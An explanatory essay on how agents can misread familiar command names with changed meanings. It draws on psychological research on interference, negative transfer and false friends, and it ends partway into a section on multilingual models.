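# When familiar words mean something new: interference and negative transfer in AI agents

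## How a familiar word can mislead an agent

In psychology, interference is the disruption of one piece of learning by another. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Interference matters for them because they apply the word meanings they learned in training to each new setting, and some settings use the same words differently. Psychologists have measured interference in people for more than a century, but direct measurements on agents are recent and few.

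Suppose a manager asks an agent to remove closed customer accounts from the active list in a company's records system but keep them for the auditors. In most software, archiving a record moves it out of sight and keeps it. In this system, the "archive" command deletes the record permanently, and a different command stores it safely. The agent archives four hundred accounts, which removes them from the active list as intended but also destroys the records the auditors need.

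To test whether a familiar word itself causes an agent's mistakes, one could compare three versions of a system. In the first, "archive" stores a record, as usual. In the second, "archive" deletes the record. In the third, the deleting command has a nonsense name, "dorvex". The agent has to learn the same fact about the changed "archive" and "dorvex", that the command destroys records, but only "archive" has an older meaning that could interfere. If the agent makes more mistakes with the changed "archive" than with "dorvex", the likely cause is the familiar word rather than the general difficulty of learning a new command.

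The surface form is the visible word. The prior meaning is what the agent already takes the word to mean (storage), and the local meaning is what the word means in this system (deletion). In the changed system, "archive" is a misleading name and "dorvex" is a neutral one.

### What sits in the weights and what sits in the prompt

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text through a network of simple connected units and adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve the network's predictions. The trained weights hold much information about how people use words, including "archive". Whoever uses the model then supplies a prompt, the text it works from on that occasion, which may include instructions, documents and the conversation so far.

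Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the prompt, so that the model can choose its next step. There is no settled definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires planning, multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and little or no human oversight. The wider definition is enough here because the "archive" mistake requires only a tool.

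A model's weights change during training, not when it reads a prompt. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines parameters, which include the weights, as the quantities that the training process can alter, and does not count the prompt among them. A sentence in the manual such as "archive deletes permanently" therefore gives the model new text to work from but does not change its stored association between "archive" and safekeeping, so the earlier meaning remains available whenever the word comes up.

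Researchers call a clash between what a model learned in training and what its prompt says a knowledge conflict. Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a review of one research group's work, that models often ignore text in the prompt that contradicts their training. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* that the choice between the two sources corresponds to a single direction in a model's residual stream, the running internal state that each layer of the network adds to. When they pushed the state along that direction, models from four families made better use of information in the prompt.

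Most of this work concerns facts, so applying it to the meanings of commands is an inference. Augenstein reports that false statements about fixed facts swayed models more easily than new statements about facts that change often, although one might expect models to hold on hardest to facts that never change. The same review gives reason for caution about laboratory results in general, because documents retrieved by actual searches rarely conflicted with what models had learned in training, and artificial datasets exaggerated how often models reject what they read.

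### Names for what goes wrong

Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning makes a learner perform worse on a new task than one who lacks that learning. If the earlier learning helps, the transfer is positive. In *Production of Negative Transfer in a Problem Solving Task* (2005), 72 students solved one problem and then worked on another that looked similar but had a different underlying structure. In three different pairings of problems, they did worse on the second problem than people who attempted it without solving the first.

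Interference is the narrower notion, and psychologists usually study it with lists of word pairs. In a typical case from *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021), people first learn the pair *house–rent* and later the pair *house–lease*. When asked for the word from the later list, they recall "lease" less well than people whose two lists shared no cue word. This is proactive interference, in which older learning disrupts newer learning. If they are asked for the word from the earlier list instead, they have more trouble recalling "rent" because newer learning disrupts older learning, which is called retroactive interference.

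An agent that reads the new definition of "archive" and still uses the command for storage shows something close to proactive interference. It would show the retroactive counterpart if it moved on to an ordinary records system and avoided "archive" there because its prompt still contained the odd definition. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so this second effect should end once the definition is gone from the prompt and from any notes the agent keeps. The proactive effect has no similar endpoint. The parallel with human memory is loose, because a person has to remember the second list, whereas an agent may fail to apply a new definition that is still in its prompt.

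A person who answers "rent" when the question calls for "lease" has made an intrusion error, giving the old response in place of the new one. Intrusions point to the source of a mistake, but counting them alone underestimates interference. Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, treat either intrusions or poorer recall than on control pairs as a sign of interference. They also describe older experiments in which overt intrusions made up only a small part of the retroactive interference. The old meaning may therefore also be interfering when an agent stalls over "archive" or picks a command that matches neither the old meaning nor the new one.

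Language learners call a misleading word of this kind a false friend. It looks the same in two languages but differs in meaning, like German *Gift*, which means "poison". Strictly speaking, false cognates are words that look alike but have separate origins. People often use the term for false friends too, but false cognates can have the same meaning, as English *much* and Spanish *mucho* do.

### How to measure transfer

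The standard measure of transfer compares learners with a control group that learns the target task without having learned an earlier one. *Transfer*, a chapter on training from the US National Academies, defines the measure as the percentage saved or lost, in speed or accuracy, relative to that group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clerks who have never used a records system learn the changed one and get 90 of 100 test tasks right, while clerks with years on an ordinary system get 72. The loss is 18 tasks, or 18/90 = 20 percent of the control group's score.

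Machine learning uses the same comparison, stated in errors. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed a formal definition, which *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) restates. Let *S* be the earlier (source) data, *T* the target task, and ε the error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

ε(*S*, *T*) > ε(∅, *T*),

where ∅ means that the same learning method runs without the source data. For the clerks the two errors are 0.28 and 0.10, and the gap is 0.18. Anyone who computes the gap must know the right answers for the target task, so an agent at work in an unfamiliar system cannot calculate its own.

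Nobody can remove only the word "archive" from a trained language model's knowledge, and an untrained model could not do the task, so the neutral name stands in for the missing control group. Suppose an agent completes 96 of 100 tasks when "archive" has its usual meaning, 90 with "dorvex", and 72 when "archive" has its changed meaning (these numbers are also invented). Of the 24 tasks lost between the usual and the changed meaning, 6 come from losing a helpful name, which also happens with "dorvex", and only 18 come from the misleading name. A study that compares only the usual and the changed meaning will therefore overstate the harm done by the misleading name.

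The substitute can also make the harm look too small. If nonsense strings are hard to handle in themselves, the control score drops. One robot experiment suggests that this effect can be modest. In *Show-Harness* (2026), Gemini-3.1 Pro steered a robot by choosing among six movement commands. Arbitrary symbols worked nearly as well as meaningful names when the prompt explained what each symbol did.

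Wu and Xiao (2026) compared all three kinds of word in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, though they tested models answering multiple-choice questions, not agents. They wrote vocabularies for an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group, then withheld the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got 14.8% of the questions wrong for words in their usual meaning, 25.3% for invented words and 44.2% for redefined common words. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra got 4.2%, 12.7% and 36.5% wrong. The error rates for redefined words were roughly 19 and 24 percentage points higher than for invented words, which serve as the control. These gaps isolate the effect of familiarity less cleanly than the "archive" design would, because the three classes consist of different words rather than one command under different names.

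Every such figure depends on a decision about what counts as a separate task. Schmidt and Young (1986), in *Transfer of Movement Control in Motor Skill Learning*, asked whether throwing a ball 20 metres and throwing it 25 metres are two tasks or one, and concluded that the line is arbitrary. For example, years of experience with ordinary records software probably help an agent with most of the changed system, such as searching and filtering, so a score over the whole system could show positive transfer even if the agent gets every use of "archive" wrong.

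### Four ways to meet a new meaning

How much trouble a misleading name causes probably depends on how the agent could learn the local meaning. Results from one of the following situations cannot safely be applied to another.

Sometimes the manual states the new meaning, such as "archive deletes permanently", and the agent only has to apply it. Strong models can usually do this, at least in short exercises. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 items in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning and then checks whether the model uses it. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. The task is harder for an agent that read the manual a hundred steps ago and has seen a lot of other text since.

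Sometimes an agent has only examples of how a word is used, with no definition. Its prompt might include a log of a colleague's session in which the list of active accounts gets shorter after each use of "archive". The list would shorten whether the accounts were stored or deleted, so an agent that starts from the usual meaning, storage, has no reason to abandon it. The agent can tell which meaning is correct only from an example where the two would produce different results, such as a failed attempt to restore an archived account.

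An agent given neither a statement of the meaning nor examples must discover it by running commands, looking at what changed, and writing down the results. This can be very hard even when no prior meaning interferes. In an experiment with no misleading names, *Show-Harness* removed the written explanations of its arbitrary symbols and left the robot agent to work out their meanings. The agent succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts, and only 23.3% of the meanings it inferred were correct.

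Finally, the definition may be missing, with nothing to show that it is. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause has no hint of the narrow meaning, and it answers wrongly when asked about a similar name outside the list. Asking again helped little with errors of this kind. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wrong first answer to 229 of the questions on the imaginary vocabularies, and on 93 of these it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further tries. For redefined common words, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

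Apart from any effect on memory, a nonsense name like "dorvex" gives an agent an obvious reason to open the manual, which a familiar word like "archive" does not. Wu and Xiao's study doesn't show whether agents do look such names up, because it did not test models that could search the source or ask a question.

### Why acting differs from answering

A wrong answer about "archive" can be corrected in the next message, but four hundred deleted accounts may be unrecoverable. Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents currently do. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. But a classifier that relied on the ordinary meaning of command names would label the "archive" call reversible unless the surrounding text revealed the local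 meaning, and a human approving the call could make the same mistake.

An agent can also stop and ask. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is some evidence that agents ask more when the work is hard. A familiar one-word command does not look hard, so this habit may offer little protection against a misleading name.

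However, an agent that runs a command can inspect the result, whereas someone who replies to a question may never learn that the reply was wrong. This helps only if the two meanings produce visibly different results soon enough. The active list looks the same whether an account has been deleted or stored, but trying the command on one dummy account and then attempting to restore it would safely reveal the difference.

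Small trials of this general kind made a large difference in *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026). The agent had procedures from two earlier revisions of its tool environment, but in the third revision the researchers had shuffled what the actions did. When the agent adopted an old procedure untested, it succeeded 24.0% of the time. When it had three small trials to check and repair the procedure, it succeeded 70.0% of the time. An agent that ignored the old procedures and tried out actions succeeded 79.0% of the time, so by the standard measure the old procedures lowered the success rate by nine percentage points. They influenced which actions the agent tested first, so it used some of its few trials on actions whose effects had changed.

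The disadvantage of imitation depended on how many trials the agent was allowed. With one trial, the imitating agent scored 21.5%, below untested copying. With six, both approaches reached 100%, though imitation still needed slightly more trials on average (2.67 against 2.46). Results also varied widely between simulated worlds, with a standard deviation of 21 points for the imitating agent, so the nine-point average is only a rough guide. The action names in this experiment were opaque codes, so the agent's record of earlier revisions misled it, rather than the everyday meaning of a word like "archive".

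## What interference theory predicts

Studies of interference usually ask people to memorise word pairs. The task is artificial, but it lets an experimenter control what a person learned first and how well, which nobody can do for a clerk's or a language model's knowledge of the word "archive". The theories built on these experiments make fairly definite predictions about when an old meaning should interfere with a new one. However, the theories disagree with one another, and one of the best-known claims did poorly when other researchers tested it.

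### Three ways to change a list

In paired-associate learning, a person studies pairs of words such as *river–clock* and *candle–horse*, where the first word is the cue and the second is the response. The experimenter shows each cue, and the person tries to say the response before it appears. This repeats until the person reaches a set score, and then the person learns a second list. Psychologists call the first list A-B, with A for the cues and B for the responses, and name each design after how the second list differs from it.

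| Design | First list | Second list | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B, C-D (control) | river–clock, candle–horse | garden–bottle, ladder–music | Cues and responses are both new |
| A-B, A-C | river–clock, candle–horse | river–bottle, candle–music | Old cues get new responses |
| A-B, A-Br | river–clock, candle–horse | river–horse, candle–clock | Old cues and old responses form new pairs |

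The small *r* stands for "re-paired". The control group also learns a first list, because practice on one list makes the next one easier even when the words are unrelated. *Meaningfulness and Degree of First-List Learning as Related to Transfer* (Knight, 1974) reviews experiments on this general gain. A person in the A-C design may therefore learn the second list faster than someone who has had no practice and still suffer from interference, which can be seen only by comparison with the C-D group.

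In the earlier example of the records system, learning that "dorvex" deletes a record resembles C-D, since the name has no earlier meaning. Learning that "archive" deletes a record resembles A-C. If "archive" deletes records and "delete" stores them safely, the system has re-paired two familiar names with two familiar effects, as in A-Br.

The oldest experiment on interference also used re-pairing. In 1893, according to MacLeod's *Interference theory*, John Bergström timed people as they sorted into piles 80 cards that each showed one of ten words or pictures. He then moved the piles and had the same people sort the reshuffled deck. They took considerably longer and often followed the old arrangement by mistake. When the second deck showed different words or pictures, the times hardly changed, so tiredness could not explain the slowing.

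### What happens to the old pairs

Suppose someone learns the word pair *river–clock* and then learns *river–bottle*. In the 1930s John McGeoch argued that the old association keeps its full strength and that interference arises only at recall, when "clock" and "bottle" both come up as answers to "river". Psychologists call this response competition. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) describes its possible results. The stronger response usually wins. If the two are nearly equal in strength, they may block each other, so that the person says nothing. The person may also think of the wrong word, recognise that it is wrong, and stay silent.

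Arthur Melton and Jean Irwin found in 1940 that as people practised the second list more, intrusions from it became more common and then much rarer, while forgetting of the first list stayed high. If competition were the only cause of forgetting, forgetting should have fallen when the intrusions did. Melton and Irwin proposed that learning the second list also weakens the first, a process they called unlearning.

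Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood tested this idea in 1959 with a method meant to remove competition. Their subjects learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, until they got every pair right in one trial. They then practised new adjectives for the same syllables, with different groups stopping after one, five, ten or twenty trials. Finally, everyone saw all eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each, so nobody had to choose between them. According to Delprato, the number of first-list adjectives subjects recalled fell steadily as practice on the second list increased, and most researchers took this as proof of unlearning.

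A later experiment suggests that many of the missing responses were still in memory but hard to recall. *A Cognitive Interpretation of Negative Transfer and Forgetting of Paired Associates* (Greeno, James and DaPolito, 1971) reports tests by James on groups of 18 people who had learned two lists of ten adjective pairs. When asked for both responses to each cue, the A-C group recalled 57% of the first list, against 88% in the control group. The A-C group then supplied 44 of the 77 responses it had missed when shown two letters of each word. When the group was then shown all the old cues and responses and only had to match them, it got 94% right.

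This dispute matters less for agents than it did for psychologists, because reading a manual does not change a model's weights and so cannot cause unlearning in the sense Melton and Irwin intended. Only the theory's account of competition could carry over to agents.

### Osgood's surface and its critics

In 1949 Charles Osgood tried to fit a mass of conflicting results into one three-dimensional diagram, the transfer and retroaction surface. Its two horizontal axes show how similar the new cues are to the old cues and the new responses to the old responses. Its height shows the effect of the earlier learning, with help above zero and interference below. The main claims, as Knight and Steinberg (1966), in *The Effects of Meaningful Similarity and Practice in the Transfer of Training*, restate them, are these:

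- If the new cues are unrelated to the old ones, earlier learning has no effect, whatever the responses.
- If the cues change and the responses stay the same, earlier learning helps, and it helps more when the cues are more alike.
- If the cues stay the same and the responses change, earlier learning interferes, though less when the new response is close in meaning to the old one.
- If both change, earlier learning interferes more when the cues are more alike.

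Osgood also supposed that opposite responses interfere most. Someone who has learned to answer a cue with "elated" should find it fairly easy to switch to "high" and hardest to switch to "low". On this view, the changed "archive" is close to the worst case, because the word is the same and destroying a record is nearly the opposite of keeping it.

Experiments have supported Osgood's claims about cues better than his claims about responses. Bergen Bugelski and Thomas Cadwallader tested sixteen combinations of cue and response similarity in 1956. Knight finds that their results agree closely with Osgood where they held the response relation fixed and varied the cues. Where they kept the cues the same and varied the responses, the results did not follow the order Osgood predicted, and people recalled fewer words when the new responses were similar to the old ones than when they were opposites.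 Kent Dallett's 1962 results were in the direction Osgood predicted, but Steinberg points out that the difference between similar and unrelated responses was not statistically significant.

Steinberg then tested this directly. Seventy-two students learned fifteen pairs, each made of a letter pair and an adjective, and then learned new adjectives for the same letter pairs. A third of the new adjectives were similar in meaning to the old ones, a third were unrelated and a third were opposed. The three kinds did not differ significantly in learning speed, response time or intrusions. This work therefore gives little reason to expect that a command that does the opposite of its usual job will be harder to learn than one that does something unrelated, although the mistakes could do more harm.

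Opposite responses can even become easier to learn if they follow a rule. Knight describes an experiment by Delos Wickens and Laird Cermak in which people did much better with opposite responses when the second list contained only opposites than when it mixed several kinds of change. Presumably they could recall the old word and reverse it. An agent might do the same in a system that inverted every command, but not in one that inverted only some.

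Edwin Martin made a more basic objection in 1965. He thought that three things carry over from the first list, and a single surface shows only their net effect. The three are knowledge of the responses, the forward association from cue to response, and the backward association from response to cue. Knowing the responses can only help, while the two associations can help or hurt depending on the new pairs. The balance depends on how meaningful the words are and how well the person learned the first list, which could explain why similar experiments gave different results.

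Backward associations matter for agents because agents use command names in both directions. An agent that reads "archive" in a log goes from the name to the effect, while one that needs to store a record goes from the effect to a name, and training has tied storage to the name "archive". An agent can therefore interpret a command correctly and still choose the wrong one, so testing only whether it knows what a command does would miss these errors. The positive transfer in Martin's scheme probably matters little here, because a language model already knows the words and operations involved.

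Osgood's surface also fails for the A-Br design, which keeps the old cues and responses but pairs them differently. The surface predicts the most help for this design, yet it usually produces severe interference. Osgood's axes measure how similar the cues and responses are, not whether the pairings are the same, so in 1965 Dallett drew a separate surface for re-paired lists. In Dallett's test, which used geometric figures as cues, re-paired lists did significantly worse than the control, but A-C lists did not. Knight's explanation is that the figures were hard to tell apart, so earlier practice with them helped enough to offset the interference in the A-C lists.

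### Competition in numbers

A simple ratio captures the idea of response competition. Let *s*<sub>new</sub> be the strength of the link between a cue and its new response, and *s*<sub>old</sub> the strength of the link to the old one. The probability that the new response wins is

P(new) = *s*<sub>new</sub> / (*s*<sub>new</sub> + *s*<sub>old</sub>).

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that reading the manual gives the new meaning a strength of 4. The new meaning then wins with probability 4/5, or 80%, against an old meaning of strength 1, but with probability 4/20, or 20%, against one of strength 16. To get back to 80%, it would need a strength of 64, sixteen times what the manual gave it. A nonsense name has almost no old meaning, so with *s*<sub>old</sub> at 0.1 the new meaning wins about 98% of the time.

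A cue can also have more than one old association. Cue overload is the idea that a cue becomes less useful for retrieving any one memory as more memories are attached to it. In the formula, the strengths of all the competitors go into the denominator. "Archive" can mean moving an email out of the inbox, packing files into one compressed file, or keeping a record for the long term. If each of these meanings had a strength of 4, a new meaning of the same strength would be retrieved only 4/16, or 25%, of the time. In a 1945 experiment by Underwood, interference grew with the number of earlier lists people had learned that paired the same cues with different responses.

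Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, developed a fuller theory in which both the number and the strength of competing memories matter. It also includes context, meaning the surroundings and state of mind in which a person learned something. A memory is easier to retrieve when the present context overlaps with the original one. Multiplying each strength by this overlap roughly accounts for context in the ratio. If the present setting shares a quarter of its features with the settings where the old meaning was learned, the old strength of 16 falls to 4, and the new meaning is retrieved half of the time instead of a fifth.

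A language model picks its next word by a rule of the same form. The network gives every candidate word a score *z*, and the word's probability is *e<sup>z</sup>* divided by the sum of *e<sup>z</sup>* over all candidates. The ratio is therefore a natural starting point for thinking about agents, but the scores may not divide neatly into an old strength from training and a new one from the prompt.

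### A rival account: storage and retrieval

Greeno and colleagues, who rejected the idea that separate links compete by strength, argued that a person learns a pair in two stages. They first store the pair as a unit, then learn to retrieve that unit when they see the cue. Earlier learning can interfere with either stage.

Interference with storage comes from persistent encoding. A person who learned *river–clock* might have thought of a clock tower on a riverbank. When "river" is later paired with "bottle", the person still tends to think of that riverbank, which makes it harder to connect the new pair. This can happen even if the person no longer remembers "clock". Interference with retrieval affects the list as a whole. To master a list, people organise its cues into a system for finding the right items, and a new list with the same cues forces them to suppress or rebuild that system.

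To separate the two, Greeno and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each person's sequence of right and wrong answers. In the model, a pair starts out unstored, may spend some trials stored but not reliably retrievable, and ends up learned. For one set of data, collected by Judith Goggin, they estimated the average number of trials for each stage:

| Second list | Trials to store | Trials to retrieve reliably | Total |
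|---|---|---|---|
| C-D (control) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| A-C | 3.5 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| A-Br | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.3 |

Reusing the cues made storage harder by the same amount in the A-C and A-Br designs. Re-pairing added difficulty only at retrieval, perhaps because both lists contained the same responses, so people could not use them to tell the lists apart. These are estimates from a model rather than direct observations. The comparison between A-C and A-Br also depends on few experiments, though the overall order agrees with earlier findings for meaningful responses.

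The strongest evidence against a simple ratio rule comes from an experiment by DaPolito. Sixty students studied three-letter words paired with numbers, and some words later appeared with a second number. The old pair had appeared once, twice or three times before the new one. With more practice, recall of the old numbers rose from 49% to 73% and 82%, but recall of the new numbers stayed at 30%, 29% and 32%. If strength matched the number of presentations, the ratio rule would have predicted recall of the new numbers to fall from 50% to 33% and 25%. Comparable words with only one number reached 48%, so having an old response did interfere, but its strength made no visible difference.

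This evidence is not conclusive, because DaPolito asked for both numbers, while the ratio describes which of two responses a person gives when only one is requested. Mensink and Raaijmakers also report that their model reproduces the independence of old and new recall without any unlearning, so a theory with competing memories can accommodate it. In the A-C experiments that Knight reviews, more practice on the first list sometimes increased negative transfer and sometimes reduced it. Three presentations of a number also cover a very narrow range of exposure compared with the difference between a rare technical term and a word that appeared very often in a model's training data.

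### From word lists to agents

Some of these accounts apply to agents better than others. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed and the new definition of "archive" stays in its prompt, so storage in the ordinary sense cannot fail unless the software around the model shortens or removes the text. Something like persistent encoding could still occur if the network processes "archive" as a word for safekeeping even while reading the sentence that redefines the word. Interference at retrieval has a clearer counterpart, because the agent must use the new definition, perhaps many steps later, while the meaning it learned in training is still available.

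Time may also affect interference differently in agents. Bergström found that interference declined as the gap between the two sorts grew from three seconds to eight minutes. For an agent, a longer gap usually means more text between a word's definition and its use. The analogy is closer if developers train a model further on the local meaning, because this changes the weights and could weaken the old association.

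Word lists may also be a poor guide to skilled work of any kind, since Mark Singley and John Anderson questioned whether negative transfer is common in practised skills. Subject to those limits, interference theory makes five predictions that experiments on agents could test.

1. Agents will make more mistakes with misleading names than with neutral ones. This is the A-C design against its control, and most of the theories agree on it. Dismukes (1973), in *Intralist Stimulus Similarity, Stimulus Meaningfulness, and Transfer of Training*, adds that familiar words are especially prone to interference. With unrelated nouns as cues, people averaged 7.65 errors on reused cues and 4.25 on new ones. With dissimilar strings of consonants the figures were 8.10 and 8.35, so reuse did no measurable harm. The strings were not free of cost, however. People needed about 16 trials to learn a first list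 of them, against 11 for the nouns.

2. Swaps among familiar terms will cause the most mistakes. A system in which "archive" deletes and "delete" archives should be worse than one in which only "archive" has changed. The evidence is the usual order of difficulty in people, with A-Br hardest, then A-C, then the control. It is not universal, and Knight mentions an experiment by Norman Slamecka in which re-paired lists showed no negative transfer. A swap that follows one simple rule throughout may also be easier than the theory suggests.

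3. The stronger the prior meaning, the greater the interference. The ratio rule implies this directly, but DaPolito's result and the mixed findings on practice make it the least secure of the five. A fair test would give the same new meaning to very common words and to rarer ones, while checking that the agent knows the usual meaning of both. If Greeno and colleagues are right, reusing a familiar name at all could matter more than how familiar it is.

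4. When agents go wrong, they will tend to act on the old meaning. An agent confused by "archive" should use it for storage more often than it picks some unrelated command. As Melton and Irwin's result shows, though, few intrusions need not mean little interference.

5. Distinctive context will help. Mensink and Raaijmakers' model implies that an old meaning competes less when the new setting has little in common with the old ones. Delprato describes a related finding by Leo Postman, Geoffrey Keppel and Karen Stark: learning a second list damaged memory of the first significantly less when the responses were of different types, such as adjectives in one list and letters in the other. Psychologists have also found that a change of material can restore recall after interference has built up, which they call release from interference. For an agent, the prediction is that "archive" will be most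 dangerous in a system that looks almost exactly like ordinary records software.

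## Experiments with false friends, in people and in multilingual models

In most word-list experiments, people learned the old pair only a short time before the new one. False friends are closer to the "archive" case, because the old meaning comes from years of use. Researchers have studied both whether a new meaning is harder to learn when the word already has one, and whether a person or model that knows both meanings still picks the wrong one. The answers can differ. Because Arabic *sus* ("chick") sounds like the Hebrew word for "horse", a Hebrew speaker may learn it quickly but still think of a horse on hearing it later.

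For an agent with the manual in its prompt, the main risk is misreading.

### New meanings for familiar words

Fang, Perfetti and Stafura (2017), in *Learning new meanings for known words*, ran an experiment much like the comparison between "archive" and "dorvex". They taught each of 25 English-speaking students 60 invented meanings, 20 for familiar words such as "weapon", 20 for rare words such as "exodus" and 20 for made-up words such as "attave". "Weapon" could mean "marked on the calendar". They rotated the meanings among the three kinds of word from student to student, so that easy definitions could not favour one kind.

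The students studied the whole list six times at their own pace. After the second, fourth and sixth rounds they typed the meanings of a sample of the words, and two raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. After two rounds the students did better on both kinds of real word than on the made-up ones. On the later tests the three kinds did not differ reliably, but the students had improved by different amounts:

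| Kind of word | Points gained between first and last test | Correct in a final matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.94 | 89.8% |
| Rare | 1.46 | 86.2% |
| Made-up | 1.73 | 83.9% |

Fang and colleagues also divided the points students gained by the seconds they spent studying. By this measure, students learned familiar words more efficiently than made-up ones in the first two rounds and less efficiently in the last four. They propose that a familiar form helps at first because the student doesn't have to learn its spelling. On this account, the advantage shrinks as the made-up words become familiar too, while the old meaning keeps competing with the new one.

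Fang and colleagues acknowledge that made-up words started lower and had more room to improve, so the gains alone are weak evidence for the second phase. In the final matching test, familiar words still had the highest score, although no two kinds of word differed reliably. The experiment therefore does not show that people end up learning new meanings less well when the words are familiar.

A test of how easily students could use the new meanings gave stronger evidence of interference. Students saw a trained word followed by another word, and judged whether the second was related to the first word's new meaning. They took longer over familiar words than over rare or made-up ones. They were also less accurate with familiar words than with made-up ones, though this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). So they had learned the new meanings but were slower to use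 them when the old meaning was well established.

This supports the prediction that stronger prior meanings interfere more, which DaPolito's experiment with words and numbers had called into question. However, students were no slower with rare words than with made-up ones. One possible reason is that some students didn't know the rare words. Before training, the students recognised only about two thirds of them as real English words.

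The two-phase account might also explain why studies of young children disagree. In experiments where children had learned little, with accuracy between 4% and 38%, they named pictures better with known words than with new ones. In a 2005 experiment by Casenhiser, children had to choose a word's meaning from several options, and they were right 72.5% of the time for new words and 11.25% for familiar ones. But the tasks also differ, because naming a picture requires the child to produce the word, which is easier if the child already knows it, while choosing a meaning does not.

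An agent can copy an unfamiliar word like "dorvex" from its manual without memorising it, so it should benefit less than a person does from a familiar word. The familiar word's old meaning can still interfere. If so, human learning scores, which include the benefit of familiarity, may understate how much worse a misleading name is for an agent than an unfamiliar one.

### False friends in a new language

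Elias and Degani (2022), in *Cross-language interactions during novel word learning*, taught spoken Arabic words to 54 Hebrew speakers who knew little or no Arabic. Of the 56 words, 14 had the same sound and meaning as a Hebrew word, 14 were false friends, and 28 were controls that resembled no Hebrew word with a related meaning. Learners heard each Arabic word, read its Hebrew translation, and later chose the translation from four options. They repeated this until they got 80% of each type right, up to a maximum of four rounds.

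After the first round, learners made errors on 3% of the words that shared a meaning with Hebrew, 20% of the false friends and 23% of the controls. The difference between false friends and controls was not statistically significant, and no reliable difference appeared in later rounds.

The results varied between learners. Elias and Degani measured phonological short-term memory, the ability to hold sounds in mind briefly, by having people repeat nonsense words. Those who did well at this needed fewer rounds to learn the false friends (a correlation of −0.51). In the second round, they also recognised false friends faster than control words. The researchers also counted how many fruits, vegetables and vehicles each person could name in Hebrew in a minute. People who named more were faster with the control words but not with the false friends.

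Elias and Degani conclude that the familiar sound of a false friend helps learners while its old meaning interferes, and that the balance between these effects depends on the learner. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the differences in speed appeared in only one round, among the 37 people who had not yet reached the target.

The test also made errors from the old meaning unlikely, because the four options came from the translations that people were learning. A person who heard *sus* would not normally see "horse" among them. The result shows that false friends need not be harder to learn, but it provides little evidence about how often people would misread them.

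The other studies that Elias and Degani review have conflicting results. Spanish speakers learned Slovak words better when the words sounded like unrelated Spanish words. Persian speakers learning French did no better or worse on false friends than on other words. But Polish learners of English did worse on false friends when they had to supply translations for English words, possibly because the test let them answer with the familiar Polish meaning.

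The new meanings also slowed recognition of the old words, an effect that resembles retroactive interference. After the lesson, 43 of the learners decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were Hebrew words. They took 686 milliseconds on average for the Hebrew words with false friends and 627 for the control words. Among 30 Hebrew speakers who had not taken the lesson, the averages were 605 and 599.

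### Related meanings and mental control

In a 2012 experiment by Rodd and colleagues, English speakers recalled a familiar word's new meaning better when it was related to the old one. For example, "hive" was easier to learn as a busy household than as a mythical monster.

Zou and Chen (2025), in *Inhibitory control facilitates learning new knowledge based on existing knowledge*, studied this with real second meanings. Forty-six Chinese speakers learned less familiar meanings of 160 English words they already knew, such as "plant" for an undercover agent. Half of the new meanings were related to the old ones, and half of the words were more common than the rest. The learners studied the list six times over two days and took tests at the end of the second day and a week later.

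Learners recognised new meanings faster on both occasions when they were related to the old ones. A week later, they could produce 93% of the related meanings and 87% of the unrelated ones for common words, and 91% and 88% for rarer words.

The effect of word frequency is less clear. In the statistical model, which adjusted for several other properties of the words, more common words were associated with slower recognition. Without these adjustments, average recognition times on the second day were slightly shorter for common words (about 600 milliseconds, against 609 for rarer ones).

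Zou and Chen also measured inhibitory control, the ability to suppress distractions and automatic responses. In one task people identified the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows, and in another they had to stop a movement they had begun to prepare. In several of the tests, people with better control took longer to recognise or produce the new meanings, although the paper's title suggests that such control helps learning. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so the scores did not clearly show that people with better control learned more.

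Zou and Chen propose that people with strong control form new meanings strong enough to compete with the old ones, and that this competition slows these people down. That could be right, but the experiment did not measure it directly. The experiment also gives little reason to expect that an agent that is good at ignoring irrelevant text will handle misleading names well.

All 160 words had an old meaning, so the experiment could not measure how much having one interferes with learning a new one. It also does not show whether a new meaning is riskier for an agent when it is related to the old one. In the recognition test, the wrong answers were new meanings of other words, so participants never had to distinguish a word's new meaning from a similar old one. If "archive" means "store for thirty days, then delete", an agent may learn the definition easily and still act as if it meant permanent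 storage.

### Choosing between meanings in multilingual models

A multilingual model's training data usually includes both meanings of a false friend, though perhaps one much more often than the other. Tests of these models therefore mostly examine whether they confuse the two meanings, rather than how they learn a new one.

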